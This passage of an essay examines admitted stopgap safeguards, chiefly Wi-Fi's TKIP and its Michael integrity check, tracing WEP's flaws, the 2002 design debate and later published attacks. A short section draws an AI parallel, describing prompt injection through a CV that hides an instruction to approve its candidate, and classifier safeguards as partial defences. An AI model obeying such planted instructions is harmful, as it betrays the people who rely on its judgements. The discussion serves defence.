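# Releasing stopgap safeguards before stronger ones exist, from Wi-Fi to AI systems

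## What is an admitted stopgap?

A stopgap is a temporary measure used until something better can replace it. In computer security, the word usually means a protection that engineers add to existing products while a stronger one is still on the way. Makers often say little about the quality of a stopgap. An admitted stopgap is one that they openly describe as weak but release anyway because they cannot yet deploy the stronger mechanism. Security engineers disagree about whether such releases reduce harm or make weak practice last longer, and people working on AI systems now have the same disagreement.

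Wi-Fi is a well-documented case. The first Wi-Fi products, in the 1990s, used an encryption protocol called WEP, which researchers publicly broke in 2001. The standard's engineers were working on a successor built on AES, a much stronger cipher, but older devices could not run it. So they also wrote TKIP, which those devices could adopt through a software update. In *Michael*, Ferguson (2002) described the part of TKIP that he had designed at the request of the chip maker Intersil, and he was unusually frank about its weakness.

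Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number that the communicating devices share, can read it. Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from altering a message on its way, so a protocol also needs an integrity check. The sender computes a short value from the message and a secret key and attaches it to the message. The receiver repeats the computation and discards the message if the two values differ. WEP's check used no key, so an attacker could change a message and adjust the check value to match.

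Engineers state the strength of an integrity check in bits. At a security level of *k* bits, an attacker's first forgery succeeds with a probability of at most 1 in 2<sup>*k*</sup>, so each added bit halves the attacker's chance. Ferguson aimed for 20 bits, or a chance of about one in a million. He expected the AES-based successor to provide 64 to 128 bits. At 64 bits, the chance is about one in 18 billion billion.

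The gap between those numbers comes from the installed base, the devices already in use. Ferguson put it at millions of Wi-Fi devices, many with slow processors. A new protection that couldn't run on them would leave them with WEP. Backward compatibility, the ability of new equipment to work with old equipment, lets a new laptop join a network through an old access point. It also gives manufacturers a reason to keep an old protocol in new products.

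### Four conditions

A protection counts as an admitted stopgap when four things hold:

1. It is weaker than its makers want.
2. The makers say so.
3. They can deploy it now, and cannot yet deploy the stronger mechanism.
4. They intend a successor to replace it.

Ferguson's paper meets all of these criteria. He wrote that the limited processors forced him to use a check "much weaker than desirable". He listed marginal security and a lack of field testing among the design's sins. He called TKIP "really a kludge" and asked the industry to phase it out as soon as possible. He also recommended that every new device include the AES-based protocol and use TKIP only to talk to older devices.

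The admission condition causes the most trouble in practice, because makers speak to more than one audience. In November 2002, a correspondent on a public cryptography mailing list doubted that a 20-bit check would survive even brief scrutiny from the researchers who had broken WEP. In *DOS attack on WPA 802.11?*, Ferguson (2002) defended his own competence but conceded that Michael, his name for the check, was "very much an on-the-edge design, due to the harsh requirements".

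Buyers, however, were told that the new protection was strong. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry body that certifies Wi-Fi products, described it that way when announcing it in late 2002 under the name WPA, and called it "very secure" in a later release (2004). Microsoft's *Wi-Fi Protected Access Data Encryption and Integrity* (2004) described WPA as an interim standard that makes Wi-Fi networking secure. "Interim" means temporary but not necessarily weak, so a customer could reasonably conclude that a good product would one day be replaced by a better one. TKIP was therefore an admitted stopgap among engineers, but its makers had told customers only that it was temporary, not that it was weak.

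### What a stopgap is not

An admitted stopgap is a weak protection that its makers want to retire. Many other weak protections are meant to stay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *defence-in-depth* as a strategy of several independent layers, so that if one fails the others still prevent harm. The makers of a layer may admit that it is imperfect without planning to retire it. For example, Ferguson's paper advised users who were serious about security to run IPSec, a separate protocol that encrypts internet traffic, on top of the Wi-Fi protection. That advice still applies when the Wi-Fi protection improves.

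Schneier's *Beyond Security Theater* describes security theater as measures that make people feel more secure without making them any safer, such as photo ID checks in office buildings. A stopgap, by contrast, has to stop some attacks that would otherwise succeed. The line can blur, since a measure may block a few attacks and reassure people about many more. A practical test is to ask what an attacker would gain if the measure were removed. Without TKIP, the owner of an old Wi-Fi card would have gone back to WEP, and a freely available program could already recover WEP's keys from intercepted traffic.

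WEP (Wired Equivalent Privacy) belongs to another class, protection that its makers present as adequate and that later fails. It was meant to be as secure as a physical cable. Because nobody released it as a temporary measure, users had no prior warning when it failed, and no replacement was ready. Such a failure can cause harm similar to that of a bad stopgap, but the makers of WEP did not knowingly trade strength for speed of release.

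### Known and unknown successors

An admitted stopgap must have an intended successor. Sometimes engineers know how to build that stronger mechanism, but practical obstacles delay it, such as old hardware or an unfinished standard. In other cases, nobody knows how to build it.

Wi-Fi was in the first situation, because the full standard had a target date and a design that people could inspect. Dennis Eaton, then chairman of the Wi-Fi Alliance, said in InternetNews' *WPA* that the standard was about a year from completion and that this was "a little too long". WPA used the parts of the draft standard that were ready and left out those that were unfinished or needed new hardware, including the AES-based encryption. The date slipped, and the successor reached the market as WPA2 in 2004.

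The other situation involves AI systems. A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. An AI agent is a system, usually built around such a model, that also acts, for instance by sending messages or running code. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say that agents differ from earlier generative models because they directly affect other systems, and list defences against prompt injection among the open research priorities.

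Prompt injection occurs when an AI system reads outside material and wrongly treats text in it as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview, and the system follows it. He contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Parameterised queries properly fix that problem, because the program sends the database its command and the user's text separately, and the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, whoever wrote the earlier parts. For that reason, he thinks it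 quite possible that no one will ever fully fix prompt injection.

Developers can still reduce the risk with a classifier safeguard, a common tool that uses a separate model to screen an AI system's inputs or outputs and block what it classifies as harmful. Because the classifier sits outside the main model, a developer can add or change it without retraining that model. It is a stopgap if the developer intends to use it only until the main model behaves better, though another company may plan to keep the same classifier permanently.

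Some cases fall between the two situations. David C mentions a simple design rule from an online discussion: when a model processes material from some party, its permissions drop to those of that party, so an agent that reads a stranger's email can then do only what the stranger could do. People can build this today. However, the news site The Record noted that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". So a successor does exist for some uses, but many developers will not want to accept the loss of usefulness. That reluctance is a less comfortable reason to cite for a weaker protection than not knowing how to build a stronger one.

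Calling a safeguard "temporary" is more informative when its successor is known. The makers can then estimate how long the stopgap must last, tell users when to replace it, and compare the harm of an early release with the harm of waiting for a definite period. Without a known successor, they have no definite period to use in that comparison, and the stopgap may turn out to be permanent even if they sincerely intend to replace it.

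### The dispute

The argument for releasing a stopgap starts with what users have until something stronger exists. *Opportunistic Security* (Dukhovni, 2014), a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, one of the main internet standards bodies, proposes that designers take no protection as the baseline and count anything above it as an improvement. Its subject is encryption between machines that cannot verify each other's identity. Such encryption defeats an attacker who only listens, but fails against one who inserts himself into the connection and impersonates one side. Dukhovni argued that protocols that also required verification had left most traffic with no encryption at all.

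A more conservative integrity check would also have slowed networks down, and Ferguson expected more administrators to respond by switching security off, which would have lowered the overall level of protection. He gave no figures to support this judgement. Much of the case for stopgaps depends on such judgements, because the benefit of a stopgap is the difference between its weak protection and whatever people would have used without it.

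Opponents doubt that a partial defence is worth much against an attacker who can keep trying. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes often about prompt injection, rejects the common claim that a mitigation which works 99% of the time is still worthwhile. He argues that parameterised queries, correctly applied, stop SQL injection every time, and that if they worked only 99% of the time, no activity that relies on SQL databases would be safe. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

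His comparison is strongest where a complete fix exists, as it does for SQL injection. Without one, developers who refuse the 99% measure must either use a weaker defence or not use the system for that purpose. David C accepts that choice and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

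The more serious objections concern how people behave once the stopgap is released. One is false assurance, the extra risk people take because they believe a weak protection is stronger than it is. Schneier observes in *The Feeling and Reality of Security* that people who make trade-offs based on how secure they feel will choose whatever makes them feel more secure. Suppose a stopgap halves the chance that a sensitive message leaks, but its reassured users send three times as many. The expected number of leaks rises by half. In general, a protection that cuts the risk per use to a fraction *r* of its former level does net harm, counted in incidents, if use grows by more than a factor of 1/*r*.

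Use did grow in something like this way after WPA was introduced. In its 2004 release, the Wi-Fi Alliance cited a market research firm that had seen a marked increase in sales to businesses once the new security was available. The buyers gained useful networks and may have judged correctly that WPA was good enough for them, so the increase does not establish false assurance. But it shows that a stopgap can increase the activity it protects, and any estimate of the stopgap's benefit has to account for that change in use.

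Candour about a stopgap's weaknesses is the obvious remedy, though even people who favour stopgaps set limits on it. Dukhovni says designers must not present unverified encryption as equivalent to verified encryption, but sees no need to interrupt users with warnings that their security may be degraded. David C warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

The other objection is entrenchment, in which a stopgap holds back its successor. One of its two forms is delay, where the successor arrives later because the stopgap has relieved the pressure to finish or buy it. In its first announcement of WPA, the Wi-Fi Alliance presented it as a way to give the standards engineers time to complete their work. That could mean time to do the work properly or simply less urgency. By 2004 the Alliance's managing director was telling customers that they "need not wait for WPA2",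 since WPA already met most needs. This was sensible advice for anyone still using WEP, but it gave customers little reason to buy WPA2.

A stopgap has a tail when it stays in use after its successor arrives. Backward compatibility is one cause. Owners who switch off the old protocol may cut off an old device, while the benefit of a cleaner network is easy to put off. Dukhovni tolerates broken algorithms to support systems already deployed, but calls it highly desirable to remove them eventually. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Security* page now describes WPA as an interim solution that WPA2 replaced in 2004, yet it still advises against buying new equipment that supports only WPA with TKIP. This advice suggests that such equipment remained available after WPA2 appeared, though the page may be out of date and doesn't show how many networks use WPA with TKIP.

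## Why did Wi-Fi adopt a protocol its own designers called temporary?

At the end of 2001, the owner of a Wi-Fi network could choose between WEP and no encryption, and by then the choice made very little difference. Ferguson counted four serious flaws in WEP and judged that together they let an attacker get around it almost completely. The responsible task group at the IEEE, which publishes the Wi-Fi standard as 802.11, needed to repair all four flaws on equipment that people had already bought. In *Wireless LAN Security Solution*, Housley (2002) told a workshop at the US standards institute NIST that a partial repair would not last because attackers would build new tools for whatever holes remained.

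### How WEP failed

WEP encrypts with RC4, a cipher that stretches a short key into a long run of random-looking bits called a keystream. The sender combines the message with the keystream by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The receiver generates the same keystream and applies XOR again to restore the message. The network's key rarely changes, so the sender also feeds RC4 an initialisation value (IV), a number that is supposed to differ for every packet. The sender transmits the IV unencrypted.

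**Reused initialisation values.** Two packets with the same key and the same IV also have the same keystream. Write *P* for a message, *K* for the keystream and *C* for the encrypted result. An eavesdropper who combines two such packets gets:

*C*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *C*<sub>2</sub> = (*P*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*P*<sub>2</sub> ⊕ *K*) = *P*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *P*<sub>2</sub>

If two WEP packets use the same key and initialization vector (IV), XORing them cancels out the keystream, and anyone who knows one message can read the other. The IV had 24 bits, which allowed about 16.8 million values. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner (2001), in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, calculated that a busy access point would use them all in less than half a day. A device that picked its IVs at random could expect a repeat after about 5,000 packets. The cards they examined did worse, because they reset the IV to zero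 whenever someone inserted them into a laptop. Most networks also gave every user the same key and kept it for months. A patient attacker could build a table of the keystreams for every IV, which would take about 24 gigabytes, and then decrypt each new packet immediately. A longer key would not have helped, because key length doesn't affect the size of the table.

WEP's integrity check was CRC-32, an unkeyed checksum for catching radio noise. It is linear, meaning that a given change to the message always causes the same change to the checksum. XOR encryption preserves such changes. *Security of the WEP algorithm* explains that an attacker can therefore flip chosen bits in an encrypted packet and adjust the checksum to match.

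WEP made each packet's RC4 key by joining an initialization vector (IV) to the network's secret key. In 2001, Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir found that with some IVs, the first byte of the keystream reveals information about the secret key. Within weeks, Stubblefield, Ioannidis and Rubin used this finding to recover a 128-bit key from a real network, with its administrator's permission (*Using the Fluhrer, Mantin, and Shamir Attack to Break WEP*, 2001). The attacker only has to listen to traffic, so the network's owner sees no sign of the attack.

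WEP's shared-key login lets an attacker join a network without learning its key. The access point sends a random challenge unencrypted, and the device returns it encrypted. An eavesdropper who records both can XOR them to obtain the keystream, then reuse it with the same IV to answer a new challenge.

### What the installed base allowed

The AES-based successor would not run on the devices already in use. Donald Eastlake, then at Motorola, put their number at more than 15 million in November 2002.

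Ferguson described a typical Wi-Fi device as having two processors. One was a 16-bit processor in the wireless chip, which ran the Wi-Fi protocol and could execute about 10 million instructions per second. The other was the main processor of the laptop or access point. A laptop's was far faster, but an access point's might execute only 20 million instructions per second.

Ferguson wanted at least the option of running the integrity check on the wireless chip. Most earlier proposals had put it on the main processor, which looks like the better place for new cryptography. But there were only a handful of wireless chip designs, from a few suppliers, and a very large number of combinations of computer, operating system and driver. Upgrading only the wireless chip therefore required a few pieces of new software instead of hundreds. Designing for the chip was a way to reach the most devices, and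 it set the limit on how strong the check could be.

The chips also encrypted with RC4 in dedicated circuits. Running a different cipher in software would have slowed devices too much, especially access points, so the temporary protocol kept RC4. It also kept the discredited checksum, because many chips could not omit it.

### What TKIP changed

TKIP therefore keeps WEP's mechanism and controls its inputs. WPA, which the Wi-Fi Alliance certified, combined TKIP with 802.1X, an existing standard for logging users in and distributing keys.

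| Flaw in WEP | Answer in WPA |
|---|---|
| Reused initialisation values | A longer IV that only counts upwards, and a new key for every connection |
| Weak RC4 keys | A mixing function that gives every packet its own RC4 key |
| Linear checksum without a key | Michael, a check that uses a secret key |
| Broken authentication | Login through 802.1X |

The mixing function computes an RC4 key from the connection's 128-bit key, the sender's hardware address and the packet's IV. The RC4 key is structured to avoid the weak keys. Because the address is an input, two devices that hold the same 128-bit key still produce different keystreams. The designers split the computation into two phases to save time. A device reuses the result of the first phase for 65,536 packets and runs only the short second phase for every packet.

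The counter prevents the sender from repeating an IV under the same key and lets the receiver reject a replay, in which an attacker records a valid packet and sends it again later. In Ferguson's draft of January 2002, the counter had 16 bits, so a device needed a new key after at most 65,536 packets. By December the task group had lengthened it to 48 bits. Housley calculated that a device running at the speeds of 802.11a, a newer and faster kind of Wi-Fi, would take about 1,090 years to use up the longer counter.

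Key renewal supports the other parts. Every connection starts with fresh keys, including a separate Michael key for each direction of traffic, so an attacker can't reuse a table of keystreams from one connection in the next.

The counter needed only minor changes to the chip's software, and the mixing function needs little computation because it works on a short key, however long the packet is. An integrity check needs more because it has to process every byte of every message. Ferguson called it "the hard problem", and it is the reason TKIP is weak.

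### Michael

Michael uses only operations that a small processor handles quickly. The sending device splits a 64-bit key into two 32-bit halves, *L* and *R*. It then takes the message four bytes at a time. It XORs each group of four into *L* and stirs the two halves together in four rounds:

1. XOR *R* with *L* rotated left by 17 bits, then add *R* to *L*.
2. XOR *R* with *L* after swapping the bytes within each half of *L*, then add *R* to *L*.
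3. XOR *R* with *L* rotated left by 3 bits, then add *R* to *L*.
4. XOR *R* with *L* rotated right by 2 bits, then add *R* to *L*.

After the last group, *L* and *R* together form a 64-bit tag, which the device attaches to the message and encrypts along with it.

Even this was close to the limit of what the hardware could handle. Ferguson estimated that it would take 13 clock cycles per byte on the wireless chip. At a typical 11 million cycles per second, a chip that did nothing else could check about 6.8 megabits per second, and an 802.11b network carried about 6 in practice. Housley put processor use on network cards at 90% in his slides and noted that vendors were already uncomfortable with the number of cycles.

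An attacker who attaches a random 64-bit tag to a forged message has only 1 chance in 2<sup>64</sup> of guessing correctly. A differential attack is more effective. The attacker starts with a genuine packet, tries to predict how altering the message will change the tag, and makes both changes by flipping bits in the encrypted packet. Ferguson required that no such prediction hold for more than 1 key in 2<sup>20</sup>, which is the 20-bit design strength.

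He then searched by computer for the best prediction. The strongest he found would work with a probability of about 1 in 2<sup>30</sup>, and he could not rule out one near 1 in 2<sup>29</sup>, so he put Michael's real strength at around 30 bits. He acknowledged that the search treated each addition as independent, which is not true in Michael, and that when he tested some predictions by experiment, the probabilities were off by up to a factor of four. He added the fourth round mainly for that reason. The extra 10 bits were a margin against undiscovered attacks. In November he described that margin as very small for a newly invented function, and the design as cut "much closer than I feel happy with".

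### One guess a minute

Neither 20 nor 30 bits of security is enough against an attacker who can keep guessing, so TKIP needed a way to slow the attacker down. Ferguson expected the best known attack to succeed within a week at 1,000 forged packets a second, and he assumed that somebody would improve it.

He noticed that a failed Michael check is almost never an accident. A packet damaged by noise must first get past the radio layer's 32-bit checksum, which catches all but about 1 in 4 billion. Even at 1,000 damaged packets a second, one would get through only about every 50 days. The receiver can therefore treat a failure as an attack and react harshly.

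In Ferguson's design, a receiver that detects a failure deletes its keys, disconnects the device and logs the event. The access point then limits failures to one a minute, turning off its radio for the rest of the minute if necessary. Ferguson expected an attacker to need about 2<sup>*k*−1</sup> attempts at a strength of *k* bits, so this limit determines how long an attack would take.

| Strength | Expected attempts | Time at 1,000 a second | Time at one a minute |
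|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2<sup>15</sup> | 33 seconds | about 3 weeks |
| 20 bits | 2<sup>19</sup> | 9 minutes | about a year |
| 24 bits | 2<sup>23</sup> | 2.3 hours | about 16 years |
| 30 bits | 2<sup>29</sup> | 6 days | about 1,000 years |

The shutdown slows the attacker by a factor of 60,000, which is worth nearly 16 extra bits of strength and adds no work for the processor. Ferguson judged the results against WEP's original aim of matching the security of a cable in an office or home. He rejected a strength of 16 bits because an attack would take three weeks, which was close to the effort of breaking into the building. An attack that took a year would clearly be worse for the attacker than a burglary.

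His figures are slightly pessimistic. If the keys change after every failed attempt, the attempts are independent, and the average wait at 20 bits is 2<sup>20</sup> minutes, or about two years. The attacker still has about a 39% chance of succeeding within the first year.

The rule changed before products settled on it. In *Michael Countermeasures*, Cam-Winget and Hayes (2003) proposed text for the standard under which a first failure only starts a timer. If a second follows within 60 seconds, the access point disconnects every device, deletes the keys and refuses new connections for a minute. Accidental failures became less disruptive, but an attacker could now make about two attempts a minute, which brings the average wait at 20 bits back down to about a year. The change also removed an assumption behind Ferguson's analysis, which had covered only the attacker's first attempt against any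 key because a failure would destroy the key. Now the key survived one failure, and an attacker who sent no more than one forgery a minute could keep working against it.

Cam-Winget and Hayes acknowledged that Michael gave "only weak protection against active attack" and that a successful forgery could help an attacker target the encryption key.

### The stronger candidates

The task group had two other integrity checks to consider. Doug Whiting, one of TKIP's designers, had proposed one called MPH, which treats the message as one very large number, divides it by a secret prime and keeps the remainder. MPH had a mathematical proof of its security, which Michael lacked, and it was very fast on some processors, including Pentiums.

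Ferguson objected that it depends on multiplication. Neither the wireless chip nor an access point built around a 386 or 486 processor could run it at an acceptable speed. Such an access point could look up results in a table instead, but each key needed its own table of about a kilobyte, and each device had a key for each direction. With 200 devices connected, the tables would take up 400 kilobytes of memory, and the access point would have to recompute a table every time a key changed. The 32-bit version also still needed the shutdown. A 64-bit version would be better, but it took twice as long and needed tables twice the size.

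MMH, the other candidate, also relied on multiplication and could not use tables at all.

These objections are specific and verifiable, and they hold if the check must run on the oldest hardware. They are much weaker if it can run on a laptop's main processor, where MPH did well. Ferguson conceded that by choosing Michael, which had no proof, the task group accepted a greater risk that someone would break it. *Security Analysis of Michael*, a later paper, showed how to produce two messages with the same tag.

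Ferguson was judging competitors to his own design, and a wireless chip maker had asked him to do the work. Housley agreed that about 30 bits was the best possible in the time available, but he was not independent either, as *New Protection for 802.11* (Arbaugh, 2002) names Housley, Whiting and Ferguson as TKIP's designers.

### Evidence or a guess?

Ferguson listed other flaws in his design besides its marginal security and lack of field testing. He had invented a new cryptographic function with a new structure, and it was safe only if other parts of the system worked properly. If a device ever reused an IV, an attacker could work out the Michael key, so a fault in the encryption would also defeat the integrity check. He warned engineers not to use Michael anywhere else without a thorough review.

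His defence is that a stronger check would be slower, and that slower networks would lead administrators to switch security off. The evidence is much stronger for one of these claims than for the other.

The claim that stronger checks were slower rests on cycle counts. Ferguson called his speeds quick estimates that needed checking on real devices. But the number of cycles Michael used was close to the number the chip could spare, so errors of 10% or 20% would not have made room for a much stronger design.

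The claim about administrators is closer to hearsay. Ferguson explained in November that it came from task group feedback. The group included vendors, who knew their customers but also had their own reasons to prefer a check that left their products looking fast. They could also make the prediction come true, since an upgrade they disliked might never have shipped. Nobody in the discussion reported how much speed an administrator would give up before turning encryption off.

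Arnold Reinhold, a critic who contributed to the cryptography mailing list, provided the only figures on actual behaviour. He quoted a news report on a survey in which volunteers had recorded almost 25,000 wireless access points, only 28% of which had WEP switched on. This supports half of Ferguson's point, because it shows how readily people ran networks with no protection, but it does not show that they did so for the sake of speed. Pete Shipley, a consultant quoted in the report, blamed the work of setting up keys on every laptop, which busy staff put off. Speed is an unlikely explanation because WEP's encryption ran in dedicated hardware. If setup effort was the main obstacle, a slower check might have deterred few users, while easier key distribution might have gained many.

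Ferguson's conclusion may still have been right, since losing a third of a network's speed would surely have annoyed some users. But when the task group chose 20 bits over something stronger, it relied on an informed guess about how users would react and had no measurements to test it.

### The argument of November 2002

Reinhold opened the debate a week after the announcement of WPA, which he called a "major and welcome improvement". His main worry was that an attacker with a laptop could exploit the shutdown by sending two bad packets, waiting a minute for the network to come back, and doing it again. Someone who transmits twice a minute is far harder to find than a radio jammer. Reinhold thought administrators who suffered such attacks would turn WPA off, and others who heard about them would never turn it on. He was using Ferguson's own argument about users against the design, with no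 more data than Ferguson had.

Ferguson had already considered the problem in his paper, and argued that Wi-Fi was easy to disrupt anyway. About ten very short bursts of interference a second would take a network down if they were timed to hit the signal an access point uses to announce itself. Triggering the Michael shutdown was also harder than it seemed, since the attacker had to capture a genuine packet, stop the intended receiver from getting it, alter it and then send it on. Unlike other forms of jamming, it would leave clear entries in the log. Eastlake said the working group had debated the weakness repeatedly and at length before discounting it. Arbaugh, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, was less comfortable, because he thought many more people could mount an attack with a laptop than with a jammer, and he doubted that vendors would all implement the shutdown correctly.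 Even so, he considered TKIP a reasonable job given the engineering constraints.

Reinhold suggested letting owners shorten the shutdown or disable it. A café that sells internet access, for instance, might lose more from an outage than from a forged packet. Ferguson refused because forging packets was already practical without the shutdown, and most owners already misconfigured their networks. He cited a saying from the task group that they had "enough efficient insecure protocols" and didn't need another.

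Other suggestions concerned the algorithm, and hardware was only part of the reason they failed. Reinhold proposed three changes, and Ferguson responded in *Possible fixes for 802.11 WPA message authentication* (2002). Shuffling the order in which Michael processes the message would not run efficiently on some existing chips. Changing the Michael key more often was feasible but would not help against the best known attack, which works equally well on any key. Linking each packet's tag to the previous one would fail for the same reason. Reinhold then proposed scrambling the tag in a way that depended on the key. Ferguson replied that this would gain very little because a differential attack can leave the tag unchanged, and that any spare cycles would be better used on Michael itself.

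Outsiders could check whether Michael was weak, but without details of the chips they could not check whether the hardware made that weakness unavoidable. Ferguson could not say which chips were unable to do the shuffling, or why, because he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. His paper likewise lists confidential chip specifications among its sources. Reinhold had asked for the constraints to be published so that others could try to do better within them.

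The strongest challenge concerned newer devices. Manufacturers had begun to ship 802.11a equipment, but there was far less of it than older equipment. Reinhold saw no reason to give it a weakened check and suggested a stronger one for any hardware that could run it. He added that a faster network would let an attacker forge packets faster. Ferguson corrected him, explaining that network speed makes little difference because the attacker spends nearly all the time waiting out the one-minute shutdowns.

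On the main point, he replied that a stronger Michael would take a couple of months and a lot of money, and he wanted to spend both on the AES-based protocol. New hardware could be built ready for that protocol and updated once it was finished. In the meantime, the alternative to shipping 802.11a products with TKIP was to ship none. He also insisted that a new standard must work on all or almost all existing devices, because people would not use one that didn't, "which is much worse". Eastlake said the group would consider a better check if it was substantially better, ran on almost all the old devices, and arrived soon.

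All of this depended on TKIP having a short life. A few months spent on a stronger check would have been worthwhile if the successor was many years away, but would have wasted effort the successor needed if it was only a year away. Eastlake expected the new hardware to be shipping within a year. In December David Wagner, who had helped to expose WEP's flaws, asked why anyone should work on a repair to WPA that would probably never reach users and would be obsolete in a few years. Ferguson was more cautious about the schedule. When Reinhold asked whether the AES-based protocol might be available sooner than the full standard, Ferguson answered that how and when it came into general use "depends mostly on politics", which he could not predict.

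## Did the Wi-Fi stopgap reduce harm, and why did it stay in use?

The designers of TKIP needed it to hold off attackers until its AES-based successor arrived, and then they needed owners to stop using it. Products with TKIP went on sale in 2003. The first practical attack on its cryptography appeared about six years later, well after the successor had reached the market. But many networks still accept TKIP more than twenty years after its release.

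### What TKIP bought

WEP, the likely alternative on old hardware, kept getting easier to break. In 2001, an attacker with an ordinary laptop needed one to two hours to recover a WEP key. *Practical Attacks Against WEP and WPA* (Beck and Tews, 2009) compares attacks by how many packets an attacker must intercept for a 50% chance of recovering the key. The 2001 attack needed 4 to 6 million, and a tool posted to an internet forum in 2004 needed about 700,000. By 2007, attackers needed 35,000 to 40,000, which they could collect from a fast network in less than a minute. Beck and Tews reduced the number to about 24,200. Anyone who recovers a WEP key can read the network's traffic and join the network.

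Their paper also described the first practical attack on TKIP, apart from guessing a weak password. After 12 to 15 minutes, the attacker had decrypted one short packet and could send about seven small forged ones, but did not have the encryption key. Forged packets can redirect a device's traffic or set off false alarms in a company's intrusion detection system, but this is far less than an attacker could get from WEP in a minute.

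The timing of the attack strengthens the case for TKIP. It came three years after the Wi-Fi Alliance had made TKIP's successor compulsory in new certified products, so TKIP lasted longer than it was supposed to be needed. This evidence is slightly weaker because someone may have had an attack earlier and kept it secret, and because attackers had little reason to work on TKIP while so many nearby networks used WEP or no encryption.

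The number of networks that benefited is harder to establish. RSA, a security company, surveyed the same routes through London, New York and Paris each year. *More Wireless, Not Enough Security* (Griffith, 2007) reported that in 2007, 48% of access points in London, 49% in New York and 41% in Paris used WPA or something newer. Between 76% and 81% used some form of encryption, which leaves roughly a third still on WEP. About half of the networks had therefore moved beyond WEP within four or five years. But the survey did not separate TKIP from its successor, or old devices with a software update from new ones that came with WPA, so it does not show how many networks moved because of the stopgap.

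Some networks stayed on WEP even though their hardware could run something stronger. In Visual Studio Magazine's *WiFi a Welcome Mat for Attackers* (2009), the security vendor AirTight described a survey of seven cities, including financial districts. It found many business-grade access points that could have run WPA or WPA2 but were set to WEP. The stopgap's designers had concentrated on making it run on the slowest chips, but it could help only where people switched it on.

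TKIP very probably reduced harm for networks that used it instead of WEP. But the evidence is about how hard attacks were, and these sources contain no count of the break-ins TKIP prevented.

### How a warning became a leak

Ferguson had calculated how long an attacker would need to guess a valid Michael tag. Beck and Tews didn't need to guess one, because they adapted an older attack on WEP called chopchop, which recovers a packet's contents one byte at a time, starting from the end. The attack worked on TKIP because TKIP still carried WEP's checksum underneath Michael.

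1. The attacker records an encrypted ARP packet, a short message that devices use to match internet addresses to hardware addresses. Its length gives it away, and most of its contents are predictable. The main unknown is the last 12 bytes, which hold the 8-byte Michael tag and the 4-byte checksum.
2. The attacker cuts off the last byte and guesses its value. Cutting the packet makes the checksum wrong, but the attacker can correct it without decrypting anything, by computing *C*′ = *C* ⊕ *D*. Here *C* is the shortened encrypted packet, and the correction *D* depends only on the guessed byte.
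3. The attacker sends *C*′ to a device on the network. If the guess was wrong, the checksum fails and the device silently drops the packet. If the guess was right, the checksum passes but Michael fails, and the device sends the access point a failure report. The attacker sees the report and knows the byte.
4. The attacker waits a minute, because a second failure within 60 seconds would shut the network down, and then starts on the next byte.

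Each byte takes 128 guesses on average, and the attacker spends most of the 12 to 15 minutes waiting. The attacker then tries values for the remaining address bytes until they match the decrypted checksum. Since anyone can run Michael backwards, they can then use the known message and its tag to compute the Michael key for traffic from the access point to that device.

TKIP's packet counter should have stopped the attacker from sending variations of an old packet. But in 2005, an extension called 802.11e divided Wi-Fi traffic into eight priority channels, each with its own counter. Most traffic used only one channel, so the others had lower counts and would accept an old packet. This also let the attacker send one forgery on each idle channel. Later researchers estimated that an attacker could send three to seven forgeries of at most 28 bytes each, depending on how many channels a device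 supported.

The softened shutdown rule also helped the attacker, because it let this attack continue at one byte a minute. Ferguson's original rule would have ended it after one byte. He had also warned against reusing an initialisation value. The attack does this by resending a packet on an idle channel, using a feature that did not exist when he wrote.

Software changes could still block this attack. Beck and Tews suggested replacing keys every two minutes or less, or stopping devices from sending failure reports, but thought it best to turn TKIP off. Armitage (2010), in *WLAN problems arising from the continued use of WPA / TKIP*, also advised British universities to turn it off. He considered the attack unlikely because it needed several conditions at once, but pointed out that frequent key changes would put more load on the servers that log users in.

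### Two packets a minute

The shutdown was the other weak point, as Reinhold had warned in 2002. Ferguson had answered that an attacker would have trouble triggering it.

Vanhoef and Piessens (2013), in *Practical Verification of WPA-TKIP Vulnerabilities*, again used the priority channels, this time to avoid having to block the original packet. The Michael tag covers a packet's priority, but the keystream does not depend on that priority. An attacker can therefore record a packet, change only its priority label, and resend it. The receiver decrypts it correctly and the old checksum passes, but the Michael check fails. Doing this twice makes the access point stop all TKIP traffic for a minute. Every device they tested was vulnerable.

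The standard requires an access point to shut down only TKIP traffic. But on most of the access points that Vanhoef and Piessens tested, the shutdown also cut off devices using the AES-based protocol. An attacker could then exploit one old device to disconnect everyone. Attackers could already disconnect devices in other ways, such as by forging disconnection messages, but those required constant transmission, and newer equipment could block them. Reinhold had been right that an attacker would need to send very little. The researchers demonstrated the attack on test equipment, so their results don't show whether it led anyone to turn WPA off, as Reinhold had predicted.

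Vanhoef and Piessens also extended Beck and Tews's attack, which could forge only a handful of tiny packets. The opening bytes of most packets are predictable, so an attacker can recover about 12 bytes of keystream from each packet overheard. Wi-Fi also lets a sender split a packet into as many as 16 fragments. By encrypting each fragment with a different piece of keystream, the attacker can send packets with 112 bytes of content, and can send as many as the network's traffic allows. Vanhoef and Piessens used this method to scan a device for open ports, the numbered entry points through which programs accept connections.

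Decrypting longer packets required a trick with Michael's two halves, *L* and *R*. If the halves return to their starting values partway through a message, everything before that point stops affecting the tag. The attacker can then put chosen data in front of someone else's encrypted packet without spoiling its tag. Getting there means adding a few four-byte filler words that bring *L* and *R* back to the start. With two filler words, the attacker tries all 2<sup>32</sup> values of the first, each with a 1 in 2<sup>32</sup> chance of working, so the search succeeds with probability:

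1 − (1 − 2<sup>−32</sup>)<sup>2<sup>32</sup></sup> ≈ 63%

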